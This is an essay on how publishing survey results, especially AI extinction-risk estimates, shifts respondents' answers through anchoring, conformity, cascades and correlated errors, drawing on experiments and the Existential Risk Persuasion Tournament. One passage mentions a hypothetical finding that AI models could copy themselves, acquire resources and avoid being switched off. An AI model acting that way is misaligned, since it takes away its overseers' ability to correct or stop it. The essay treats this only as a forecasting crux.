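A survey's overall result can barely change even when many people change their answers. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (2022), Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues followed 1,007 Polish voters through the last month before the 2019 parliamentary election. Support for the two leading parties fell only from 64.1% to 62.8%. But 14.4% of those parties' supporters (about 9% of the whole sample) switched to a smaller party, and 22.1% of the smaller parties' supporters (about 8% of the sample) switched to a leading one.

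Lammers and colleagues counted every switch, whatever the reason, so the polls may have caused only some of them, but who switched is still informative. Before the election, participants had taken a quiz on Polish politics and answered questions about their motives. People who did badly on the quiz were more likely to switch to a leading party. People with a strong need to belong were not, which is surprising if voters follow polls to be on the winning side. The pattern fits informational influence better, or at least a rule of thumb that the majority is usually right.

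The people who moved to smaller parties tended to care more about equality. In two follow-up experiments, about 400 Americans and Europeans imagined voting for a candidate who was far ahead or far behind. Some were also asked to imagine that they had forgotten a little about the election, and others that they wanted both candidates to have a say. Those who imagined forgetting were more willing to abandon a losing candidate, and those who imagined wanting both to have a say were more willing to abandon a winning one, though in Europe this second difference could be due to chance. Because participants were told which motive to have, these experiments are weak evidence about how voters behave unprompted.

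After seeing a chart of others' estimates of extinction risk, a forum member who isn't very worried might lower their answer to 1% because the chart looks inflated to them, while an undecided member might raise theirs. These changes could cancel out, so moderators who compared only the averages might conclude that the chart had no effect. They would need to compare each person's answers before and after seeing the chart, and to have another group answer twice without seeing it, because some people change their answers anyway.

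### When the answer is a number

Someone who becomes slightly less keen on a party usually still votes for it, whereas even a small change of mind can alter a numerical estimate. Seeing others' answers also changes people's estimates of unfamiliar quantities much more than their opinions on policy.

Holm and colleagues asked 732 Americans to estimate the average price of a room in a four-star hotel in Rome on a particular night. Before estimating, one group had to say whether the average was higher or lower than $134, and another whether it was higher or lower than $546. The first group's average estimate was $292 and the second's was $481. The starting numbers differed by $412 and the estimates by $189, so each extra dollar in the starting number added about 46 cents to the estimate. This is more than three times the 0.135 from the policy experiment.

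Holm and colleagues' experiment involved no majority, and nobody told participants that the numbers were good estimates. If a survey shows people an average and their answers move half the distance toward it, much of that movement could therefore be anchoring. But the experiment doesn't isolate anchoring perfectly. The numbers were the lowest and highest real prices for that night, and although participants weren't told this, some may have taken them as hints. Anchors that people know to be random tend to have smaller effects.

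The gap between the two anchor groups was smaller among other participants, who drew a histogram of how they thought prices were distributed instead of giving a single number. It was $80, compared with $189 for single numbers. Both anchors also made the histograms narrower than those of people who had seen no anchor, so seeing a number can affect how uncertain people appear as well as their best guess.

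*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known experiment on showing people each other's estimates. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They sat in separate cubicles and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones.

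Students who saw other people's estimates moved their own closer together, while those who didn't see any hardly changed theirs. The groups' combined estimates became only slightly more accurate, if at all. The range of answers shrank so much that the truth often ended up near its edge or outside it. Yet the students who had seen the other answers became more confident.

Conformity is an unlikely explanation, because the students answered privately and could earn money only by being accurate. That leaves informational influence and anchoring. The experiment could have distinguished between them if some groups had seen random numbers instead of each other's estimates.

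The first answers may not have been fully independent either, because they seemed to vary less in groups whose members were going to see each other's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may have felt uneasy about submitting a number far from everyone else's, which would be a kind of publication effect.

The choice of average matters as well. The correct number of murders was 198. The median first guess was 170, but a few enormous guesses pulled the mean up to 838. When students saw an average, it was the mean. The forum has a milder version of this problem, with a mean of 15% and a median of 5%. Suppose every member moves a quarter of the way towards the figure on the chart:

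| Figure on the chart | Calm members move from 5% to | Worried members move from 30% to | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all members, 5% | 5% | 23.75% | 12.5% |
| Mean of all members, 15% | 7.5% | 26.25% | 15% |
| Mean of last year's respondents, 20% | 8.75% | 27.5% | 16.25% |

Showing respondents the true mean doesn't change the mean of their answers. Showing them the median, which is just as accurate, lowers the mean by 2.5 points. In all three cases, the gap between the two camps shrinks from 25 points to about 19, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

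Other experiments have found that people make better estimates after seeing what others think. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, players of an online game guessed a proportion three times and saw other players' guesses in between. Their median error fell from 11.9 points to 10.0 and then to 9.8. This may sound like the opposite of the Zurich result, but the two can both be true, because of an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use:

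squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their answers

If the variance falls and the error on the left stays the same, the members' own errors must have fallen on average. Suppose the truth is 250 and two people guess 100 and 300. Their average is 200. If both then switch to 200, the first is much closer to the truth and the second is no further from it, but the average is still 200. Someone reading the results would see two people in perfect agreement and might trust the figure more. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns about exactly this false impression of consensus. Whether the group's average improves depends on how the first estimates were spread, according to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. (The next section asks when following the group is a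 good idea.)

### Whose average is it?

The forum's moderators could show members the forum's own average or another group's. One might expect people to follow their own side and ignore or defy the other. *Descriptive norms can “backfire” in hyper-polarized contexts* describes it as a standard finding that people respond less to information about groups unlike themselves. In one hotel, for example, information about other guests increased towel reuse more when those guests had stayed on the same floor or in the same room. The paper argues that such information can even backfire where people are deeply divided.

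Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2019), in *Conformity to the descriptive norms of people with opposing political or social beliefs*, tested whether people move away from their opponents' answers and found that they moved toward them. They asked Americans whether they would report a man who had robbed a bank and given the money to a run-down orphanage. Everyone read that 60% of people on their own side had chosen one of the two options. Half of them also read that 85% of people on the other side had chosen the opposite, which made them less likely to choose their own side's option.

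In the first experiment, which defined the sides by issues such as gun control, the shift could have been due to chance. In the second, which used political parties and analysed 508 people, the shift was clear. Telling people what most of their own party chose multiplied their odds of favouring that choice by 1.8, and also telling them about the opponents' larger majority roughly cancelled that effect. But the moral puzzle about the robber had nothing to do with party politics. A Democrat who follows Republicans on it might not follow them on immigration, and a worried forum member who sees what AI sceptics think about extinction might not follow them either.

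Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) ran a similar comparison in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, using three Delphi surveys about breast reconstruction and surgery for cancers of the bowel and oesophagus. Patients and health professionals rated from 1 to 9 how important it was to measure various outcomes, or to tell patients about them. Before the second round, a random half saw only their own group's ratings, and the rest saw both groups'. The second round had 254 professionals and about 420 patients.

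Participants changed roughly half of their ratings, whether they saw ratings from their own group or from both groups, though professionals in the oesophagus survey changed more than three-quarters. Seeing both groups' ratings brought patients and professionals closer together. They agreed on whether to keep 74% to 94% of items, depending on the survey, compared with 65% to 82% when each group saw only its own ratings. In the bowel cancer survey, for example, patients first gave "passing blood" an average rating of 7, and professionals gave it 5. Afterwards, 79% of patients who saw only other patients' ratings rated it as essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings.

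Not every change went in the expected direction. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed more highly than patients did, yet patients who saw the professionals' ratings became less likely to call it essential than patients who did not. Because everyone saw some feedback, the trials cannot show how many ratings would have changed without any.

### Specialists and an unknown probability

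Estimates of extinction risk share features with answers that shifted a lot in these experiments. They are numbers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's test with percentages and odds suggests that many people have no stable number in mind. AE Studio's respondents misjudged what their peers believed, so they would have learned something from a chart of the results. But well-informed Polish voters were less likely to join the leading parties, and people with strong opinions on a policy barely reacted to polls about it. Forum regulars who have argued about AI risk for years may therefore change their answers less than ESPAI's typical respondent, who knows a lot about machine learning but may have given little thought to extinction.

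None of these experiments asked specialists for the probability of something that nobody can check. The Zurich students knew that they would soon see the right answer and be paid for getting close to it. A researcher who shifts an estimate of extinction risk towards the community's average won't be shown the right answer or lose money for missing it, so conformity could play a larger part. In most of the experiments, people also answered within minutes of seeing the figure, and saw it only once or a few times, whereas a member who reads the forum's chart in January may see it quoted for months before the next survey.

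ESPAI's organisers could test this without deceiving anyone. In 2023, the median answer to the most widely asked extinction question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The organisers could show the median to one random group and the mean to another, then ask both for their own estimates. If researchers responded as weakly as the Americans did to polls on policy, the two groups' averages would differ by 1.5 percentage points. If they responded as strongly as people did to the hotel prices, the difference would be about 5 percentage points.

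If answers varied as much as they did in 2023, the organisers would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference, a number ESPAI could easily recruit. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 3,600 in each group, more than the entire 2023 sample. They could use fewer people if they also recorded an independent first answer from everyone and measured how much each person changed it.

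## When does following the group improve a belief?

A forum member who raises an estimate from 5% to 12% after seeing the chart could be making it more accurate or less, depending on what the other members know that this one doesn't and how well the chart reflects that knowledge.

Suppose ten people guess the price of a hotel room, and each guess typically misses by $90, in either direction, independently of the others. Many of the errors cancel out, so the average of the ten guesses typically misses by 90/√10, or about $28. Each person would do better to adopt the average than to keep their own guess. Someone whose guesses are usually twice as close as the others' should still move toward the average, but not as far. Their guess should count four times as much as each of the others, which gives it 4/13 of the weight instead of 1/10.

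### How a published average can produce agreement

When people with independent evidence estimate a probability, they often shouldn't stop at the average of their answers. Suppose five forum members agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% before they look at any evidence. Each then reads a different study. An alarming result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and the reverse is true of a reassuring result. Four members read alarming studies, which triple their odds from 1:4 to 3:4, so they answer 43%. The fifth reads a reassuring study and answers 8%. The moderators publish the mean, 36%.

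Everyone knows that each answer was either 43% or 8%, so they can work out from the mean that four of the five studies were alarming. The reassuring study cancels one of the four, and the other three multiply the original odds by 27. The odds are now 27 to 4, so all five members should answer 87%. That is higher than any of the original answers because each member now has the evidence from five studies instead of one.

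In *Agreeing to disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probability for an event and each then receives private information, they must agree once their updated probabilities are common knowledge. This means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved in *Common Knowledge and Consensus with Aggregate Statistics* (1983), published in Econometrica under a different title in 1986, that a group must also agree if only a suitable statistic of their probabilities is common knowledge. If people don't agree after the first announcement, the organisers can let them update, announce the new statistic, and repeat. This process reaches agreement in a finite number of steps, as long as there are finitely many things each person could have learned.

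However, the choice of aggregate matters. If the moderators had published the median, 43%, members would have learned only that at least three studies were alarming. The four who had read alarming studies would then answer 73%, and the fifth 55%. Members would learn nothing from the new median of 73%, because everyone could have predicted it, so they would still disagree. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of individual figure. Bergin (2001), in *Common Knowledge with Monotone Statistics*, showed that even an aggregate that rises whenever any individual's figure rises can be common knowledge while the individual figures still differ.

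Real communities are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. A sixth member who started at 2% instead of 20%, and accepted all the evidence from the five studies, would end up at 36% while the others were at 87%. Much of the disagreement about extinction probably comes from different starting points like these, and a chart cannot remove those differences. Members also have to know how the others formed their answers. If the four alarmed members had all read the same study, they would still have answered 43%, and the published mean would still have been 36%. But the one alarming study and the one reassuring study would cancel out, so the right answer would be 20%. Members could not tell from the chart whether to move to 87% or return to 20%.

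### Six votes and two pieces of evidence

People who follow each other can also leave good evidence unused, even when each of them is being sensible. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an informational cascade as a situation in which a person who has seen what others did does best to copy them, regardless of the person's own information.

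Suppose members vote one at a time, in a public thread, on whether a new safety test for AI models works. Each has tried the test once in private, and each trial has a two-in-three chance of being right. Before the trials, members thought the test was equally likely to work or not. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own trial. The test works, but the first two members' trials wrongly indicated that it doesn't.

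| Member | Result of own trial | What earlier votes reveal | Public vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Nothing | "Doesn't work" |
| 2 | Failure | One failure | "Doesn't work" |
| 3 | Success | Two failures | "Doesn't work" |
| 4 | Success | Two failures | "Doesn't work" |
| 5 | Success | Two failures | "Doesn't work" |
| 6 | Success | Two failures | "Doesn't work" |

The third member has evidence of one success and two failures, so the chance that the test works is one in three, and voting against it is reasonable. The fourth member realises that the third would have voted against the test after either result, and so learns nothing about the third trial from that vote. The fourth member is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who comes later.

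Someone who knew the results of all six trials would give the test an 80% chance of working, but someone who treated the six votes as six independent failures would give it a 1 in 65 chance.

The first two members both get the wrong result one time in nine, and both get the right result four times in nine. Otherwise their votes cancel out, and the next two members start again. So one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, however many people vote. If 101 members voted without seeing each other's votes, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

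Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that cascades can also explain why mass behaviour is fragile. In the example, everyone relies on the same two failures. If someone posted the records of two more trials, both successful, these would cancel out the failures, and the next member whose own trial had succeeded would vote the other way.

Surveys that ask for probabilities are less exposed to this problem than yes-or-no votes. If the third member could have answered "33%", the fourth would have known that the third trial had succeeded, because after a failure the answer would have been 11%. Rounding removes some of this advantage, and ESPAI's respondents seem to have rounded their answers. A researcher whose private evidence moves them from 5% to 6% may still write 5%. A cascade could develop over several waves even if the organisers hide the results until each wave closes.

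### How 59 people can count as nine

Even people who have never seen each other's answers can make the same mistakes if they learned from the same sources. Experts often have similar training, look at the same data and use the same methods, as Broomell and Budescu note in *WHY ARE EXPERTS CORRELATED?*

Suppose *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. If each person's error has variance σ², the variance of their average error is:

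σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of *m* people with independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as accurate as the group:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Broomell and Budescu credit this result to Clemen and Winkler, who called the limits on what dependent sources can contribute "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

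The Summit on Existential Security published answers from 59 people. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, their answers together would be about as informative as those of nine people whose errors were independent. The table compares the 59 with the 2,778 people who answered ESPAI's 2023 survey.

| Correlation between errors | 59 people count as | 2,778 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,778 |
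| 0.01 | 37 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own, and averaging removes only the second. A group, however large, therefore counts as at most 1/ρ independent people, where ρ is the correlation between its members' errors. ESPAI's respondents probably share fewer sources than people who attend the same small event and read the same memos, so their errors are probably less correlated. Still, if the correlation were 0.1 in both groups, increasing the sample from 59 to 2,778 would make the average only slightly more accurate.

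Nobody knows how correlated the errors in extinction estimates are, because nobody can observe them. In other fields, researchers have measured how closely experts' judgements agree. When 13 managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These numbers can't simply go into the formula. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so their errors may be much less correlated than their forecasts.

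Following the group can improve a belief even when members' errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, the average of 59 people's estimates is typically off by about a third as much as one person's estimate, compared with 13% as much if the errors were independent. A member who moves to the average has probably improved their estimate, but if they treat the 59 answers as independent, they will think it is about 2.6 times as precise as it is.

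There is also a mathematical reason to include people who disagree. Broomell and Budescu describe a formula from Robin Hogarth for how well a group's average tracks the truth. If ten experts' forecasts each have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.6 with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.63 with the truth. For ten less accurate experts, whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.4 with the truth and 0.2 with each other, the average has a correlation of 0.76 with the truth. The summit's organisers could therefore have a good reason to invite critics even if they thought them less well informed than their usual guests.

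### Groups that became more accurate

In the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates became more alike, but the groups' combined estimates hardly improved. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a larger improvement and explained it in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), describes that experiment in detail.

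The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Participants estimated something from an image, such as how many candies were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. They answered three times and earned money if their last answer was accurate. In 13 groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of their contacts' answers between rounds. In another 13, one randomly chosen person had many more contacts than anyone else. Eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

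In the groups with equal contacts, the spread of answers fell by 43% between the first round and the last. The average error of individuals fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12%, and the error of its mean by 10%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3%, and neither the mean nor the median became significantly more accurate, so practice cannot explain the improvement.

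The mean became more accurate because people whose first answers were further from the truth revised them more, which gave people with better answers more influence on the final mean. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the average, the mean would have stayed the same. The less accurate people revised more even when the researchers compared people who had started equally far from their contacts' average. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* reports the same pattern among clinicians making diagnoses.

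The results were much less reliable when one person had most of the contacts. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that person's first answer would pull the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it would pull the group away. Across all the questions, there was no reliable improvement.

Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few participants to detect improvements of this size. But equal influence isn't always best. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in all, including those from Zurich and from Becker's study. Groups with equal influence made smaller errors when first answers clustered symmetrically, but groups in which some people had more influence did better when a few answers were far higher than the rest. Equal influence gives these extreme answers their full weight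 in the average, whereas a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have given one.

Estimates of extinction risk are skewed in this way, which is why ESPAI's mean is so much higher than its median. More importantly, the benefit Becker found depends on accurate people being harder to move. This seems plausible when people are counting candies, since someone who has counted carefully has reason to be confident. On extinction, the members who refuse to move may know more, or they may just have argued for their position in public. If the forum's 400 worried members stayed at 30% while the 600 calm ones moved a fifth of the way from 5% to the published mean of 15%, the mean would rise to 16.2%, towards the members who didn't move, whether or not they were right.

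A community with a few famous writers may also resemble Becker's groups with one central person. Publishing an average could reduce those writers' influence, because each of them would count as only one respondent. But a published average gives no weight to members who didn't answer the survey.

### A model of selection and feedback

A simple model can illustrate what happens when a community repeatedly reads survey results from an unrepresentative sample of its members. None of the model's numbers come from a real survey.

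Suppose the members of a community privately put the risk at 10% on average, but the people who answer its survey average 20%. Nobody has seen any results before the first wave, and the organisers then publish 20%. In every later wave, the answer each member would give, whether or not they respond, is a fifth of the way from their own opinion to the last published figure. A fifth is between the effect of published polls on policy opinions in the American experiment (0.135) and the effect of starting numbers on estimates of hotel prices (0.46). No new evidence about AI appears.

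The outcome depends on whether members merely adjust their answers or change their minds.

If private opinions stay fixed, the mean answer across the whole community is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 12%, from the second wave onwards. The respondents' mean stays at 20%, because they move towards their own average. The organisers would publish the same number every year and might conclude that publication had no effect. Even if they then persuaded every member to respond, they would find 12% instead of the 10% that members privately believe on average.

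Suppose each answer becomes the member's new opinion, and members shift again when they see the next chart. If the same people respond every time, they still average 20%, and the average for the rest of the community gradually rises to that level. If instead the respondents in each wave are ten points above the community's current mean, that mean rises by a fifth of the gap, or 2 points, per wave.

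| Wave | Opinions stay fixed: community's mean answer | Opinions change, same respondents: community's mean | Opinions change, ten-point gap persists: community's mean | Opinions change, ten-point gap persists: published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 13.6% | 14% | 24% |
| 4 | 12% | 14.9% | 16% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 15.9% | 18% | 28% |

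The spread of answers shrinks in all three versions, even without new evidence. It falls by a fifth only once if opinions stay fixed, but with every wave if they change, leaving 41% of the original spread by the fifth wave.

The version with a persistent gap could not last long in a closed community, because a group of respondents ten points more worried than average gets harder to find as members' opinions converge. The gap could persist if calm members kept leaving the survey, or if newcomers kept the range of opinions wide. The second is realistic for a community that recruits people who are worried about AI, though the newcomers would also change the community's mean directly.

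The model is also pessimistic because it assumes that members don't correct for who responded and that no new evidence appears. Members who knew that respondents were ten points more worried than everyone else could subtract ten points from the chart before reacting to it, and the community's mean would then stay at 10%. New evidence does appear in reality, and if it were strong enough, it could pull opinions back faster than the charts moved them, although no known outcome can do this for beliefs about extinction.

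### Figures that stay correct after publication

When opinions change and the same people keep responding, the community's mean gets closer to 20% with each wave. The survey's initial error of ten points eventually almost disappears because the community comes to believe the published number, not because the organisers have improved their sample.

In 1954, three economists studied when a published prediction can be correct even though people react to it. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may lead some voters to join the expected winner and others to support the underdog. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) covers social and economic predictions more generally. A forecaster who knows how people will react can often find a figure that will still be correct after they do, even though each correction to the forecast causes a new reaction.

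Call the published figure *p*, and let *F(p)* be the result after people have read it. The forecast remains correct if *F(p) = p*. Suppose both numbers are percentages and a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result must equal it at least once.

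The forum's moderators could use this reasoning. Suppose again that the worried members never move from 30%, while the calm ones move a fifth of the way from 5% towards the published figure. The mean after publication is then:

F(p) = 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × p) = 14.4 + 0.12p

If the moderators surveyed everyone in private and published the true mean of 15%, the mean would rise to 16.2%, so their chart would no longer be accurate once members had read it. If they published 16.4% instead, the mean would rise to match it. Only 16.4% would still be correct after publication, but it is 1.4 points higher than members' mean belief beforehand.

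Sometimes every figure a survey could publish would turn out wrong. This would happen if members answered 20% to raise the alarm whenever the chart showed 15% or less, and 10% whenever it showed more. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where publishing a forecast would otherwise make it wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, was less optimistic about whole economies and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

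Many different published figures can also match the results of a later survey. If every member simply adopted whatever figure the chart showed, the moderators could publish 3% or 60%, survey all 1,000 members the next day, and get the same figure back, even though the members' average belief before they saw the chart was 15%.

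## What happened when AI forecasters saw each other's estimates?

For four months in 2022, the superforecasters and specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to change each other's minds about human extinction. They could see how far apart they were, and the Forecasting Research Institute offered prizes for good arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The tournament is much closer to a community reading its own estimates of extinction risk than the experiments with hotel prices and refugee policy are.

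### Four rounds of forecasts

There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Everyone first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. Next, they merged the two kinds of team and asked for another revision. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

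Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions further prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, the organisers could not wait for the answers, so they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate predictions of others' views scored highest. This rewarded people for finding out what the others believed, but not for agreeing with them.

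The table gives the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

| | Private forecasts at the start | Forecasts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction fell by about half in percentage points, but the ratio between them shrank much less. The experts still thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Karger thought the two groups hadn't converged much.

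All of the convergence came from the experts, whose median fell to 3%, close to the midpoint between the two groups' starting medians (3.25%). The superforecasters also lowered their median, which moved them slightly further from the experts' original position.

That fall shouldn't be attributed entirely to the superforecasters. Their own median also fell by about a quarter, which the experts' higher estimates can't explain. If the experts' median had fallen by the same proportion, it would have dropped to about 4.6% without any influence from the superforecasters. Karger suggested that news of growing attention to AI safety might have reassured people during the tournament. People may also lower their estimates of an unfamiliar disaster after thinking about it for longer. Every participant went through the discussions, so there was no comparison group that forecast repeatedly without seeing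 anyone else's answers.

The convergence is statistically significant under a conventional test, but that test assumes the forecasts were independent. They were not, because teammates had spent weeks reading the same arguments, and Karger advised against putting much weight on the result.

About half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But the final median in the table covers 29 of the 32 AI experts, so it probably includes the last forecasts of some who had already left. Anyone who left before the teams merged could not have responded to the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have moved further than the median suggests.

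### What the medians leave out

Members of a forum mostly see the views of their own side, so the most useful comparison for a forum survey would be the spread of answers within each team before and after its first discussion. Suppose the members of an expert team start with answers between 1% and 20% and a median of 6%, then talk to each other and all settle on 6%. Their median hasn't changed, although almost everyone has changed their answer. The two groups could therefore have failed to agree with each other even if the members of each group conformed strongly.

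In a post on the tournament's AI results, written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that people with better reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' forecasts, tended to give lower risks. Among the AI experts, the five best predictors had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. Those five may have lowered their estimates after learning how low the superforecasters' were. But people who already believed the risk was tiny would also have found it easier to guess that others did, and five people are too few to show which explanation is right.

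The discussions between the two groups may have been too shallow to change minds. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the effort to persuade people was spread over too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes McCluskey's account, in which the main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to Judea Pearl's work, and the objection weakened, but other objections probably never came up. The experts and superforecasters had already been working for months when they met, and nobody required them to post.

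Karger gave an example of an unproductive exchange. An expert would base a forecast on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Informational influence requires people to treat someone else's estimate as information, and the superforecaster refused to do that. On other questions, people changed their forecasts after someone reminded them of a fact they had forgotten.

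Neither group clearly deserved more deference from the other. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately, which suggests they should have listened to the experts more on this subject. But they couldn't have known that in 2022, and predicting test scores is different from predicting extinction. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most still didn't want to change their forecasts.

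### Sceptics and worriers, for up to 100 hours

The institute had meanwhile begun a smaller project to find out why people disagreed. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people with more extreme views than the tournament's two groups. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, neither side moved much towards the other's view.

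Karger concluded that poor engagement was not the reason, since by the end the participants largely understood each other's arguments. That seems right for these 22 people, but the organisers chose them because they disagreed so strongly. In the American experiment on policy polls, people with firm opinions also hardly changed their views. A forum's undecided members might behave quite differently.

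The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One candidate was a finding by an independent evaluator, such as METR, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought such a finding had only a 1% chance. Multiplying the 0.9-point rise by that 1% gives less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so they did not expect to learn much from waiting. The best question the two sides found was likely to close only about one point of a gap of 20 points or more.

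The two sides' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly similar. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in population, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. Someone who had seen only the two headline figures, 25% and 0.1%, could not have known this and might have assumed that the sceptics expected AI to stay weak or safe forever.

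### A reader who did update

People who only read about the tournament could react to its results without having argued with anyone. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, which is popular with people who worry about AI, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. After seeing the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3%, the blogger asked whether an ordinary person may disagree with both experts and proven forecasters, and lowered the estimate to between 20% and 25%. The blogger thought the tournament could justify a figure of 5% at most. The change covered between 29% and 46% of the distance from 33% to 5%, which is at the upper end of what the earlier experiments found.

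In this half-joking report from one person, the totals led the author to lower their estimate, but McCluskey's description of the sceptics' arguments had the opposite effect, because the author found those arguments weak. The author might have lowered the estimate further if the tournament had published only its medians.

The post also discusses a way to limit the harm when people defer to each other. A person can act on the experts' view but still report their own private estimate, so that readers don't count the same opinion twice and set off a cascade. A survey using this idea would have to ask separately for the private estimate and the one the person acts on.

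### An audience that heard arguments

At the Harvard event in March 2026, people heard arguments and were not shown a chart. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin also wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event.

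After seeing each other's estimates, 54 of the 89 forecasters chose the same range as before, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one. The mean rose by about six points, to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. Those figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%, so this was the smallest rise possible.

Newcomers changed their answers most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answers and nobody lowered them, an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answers, and two lowered them. Americans responded in a similar way when they saw polls about policies they had no firm opinion on, so researchers who found this pattern in a survey could not tell from it whether members had reacted to a chart or to an argument.

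Some of the audience may also have guessed what others in the room thought from the questions or the applause. A second audience that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture would have shown how much people's answers change anyway.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) included a comparison of this kind. The survey went to 1,090 people who worked on machine learning or AI safety, and 111 took part. Halfway through, each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention human-level AI or extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with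 nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

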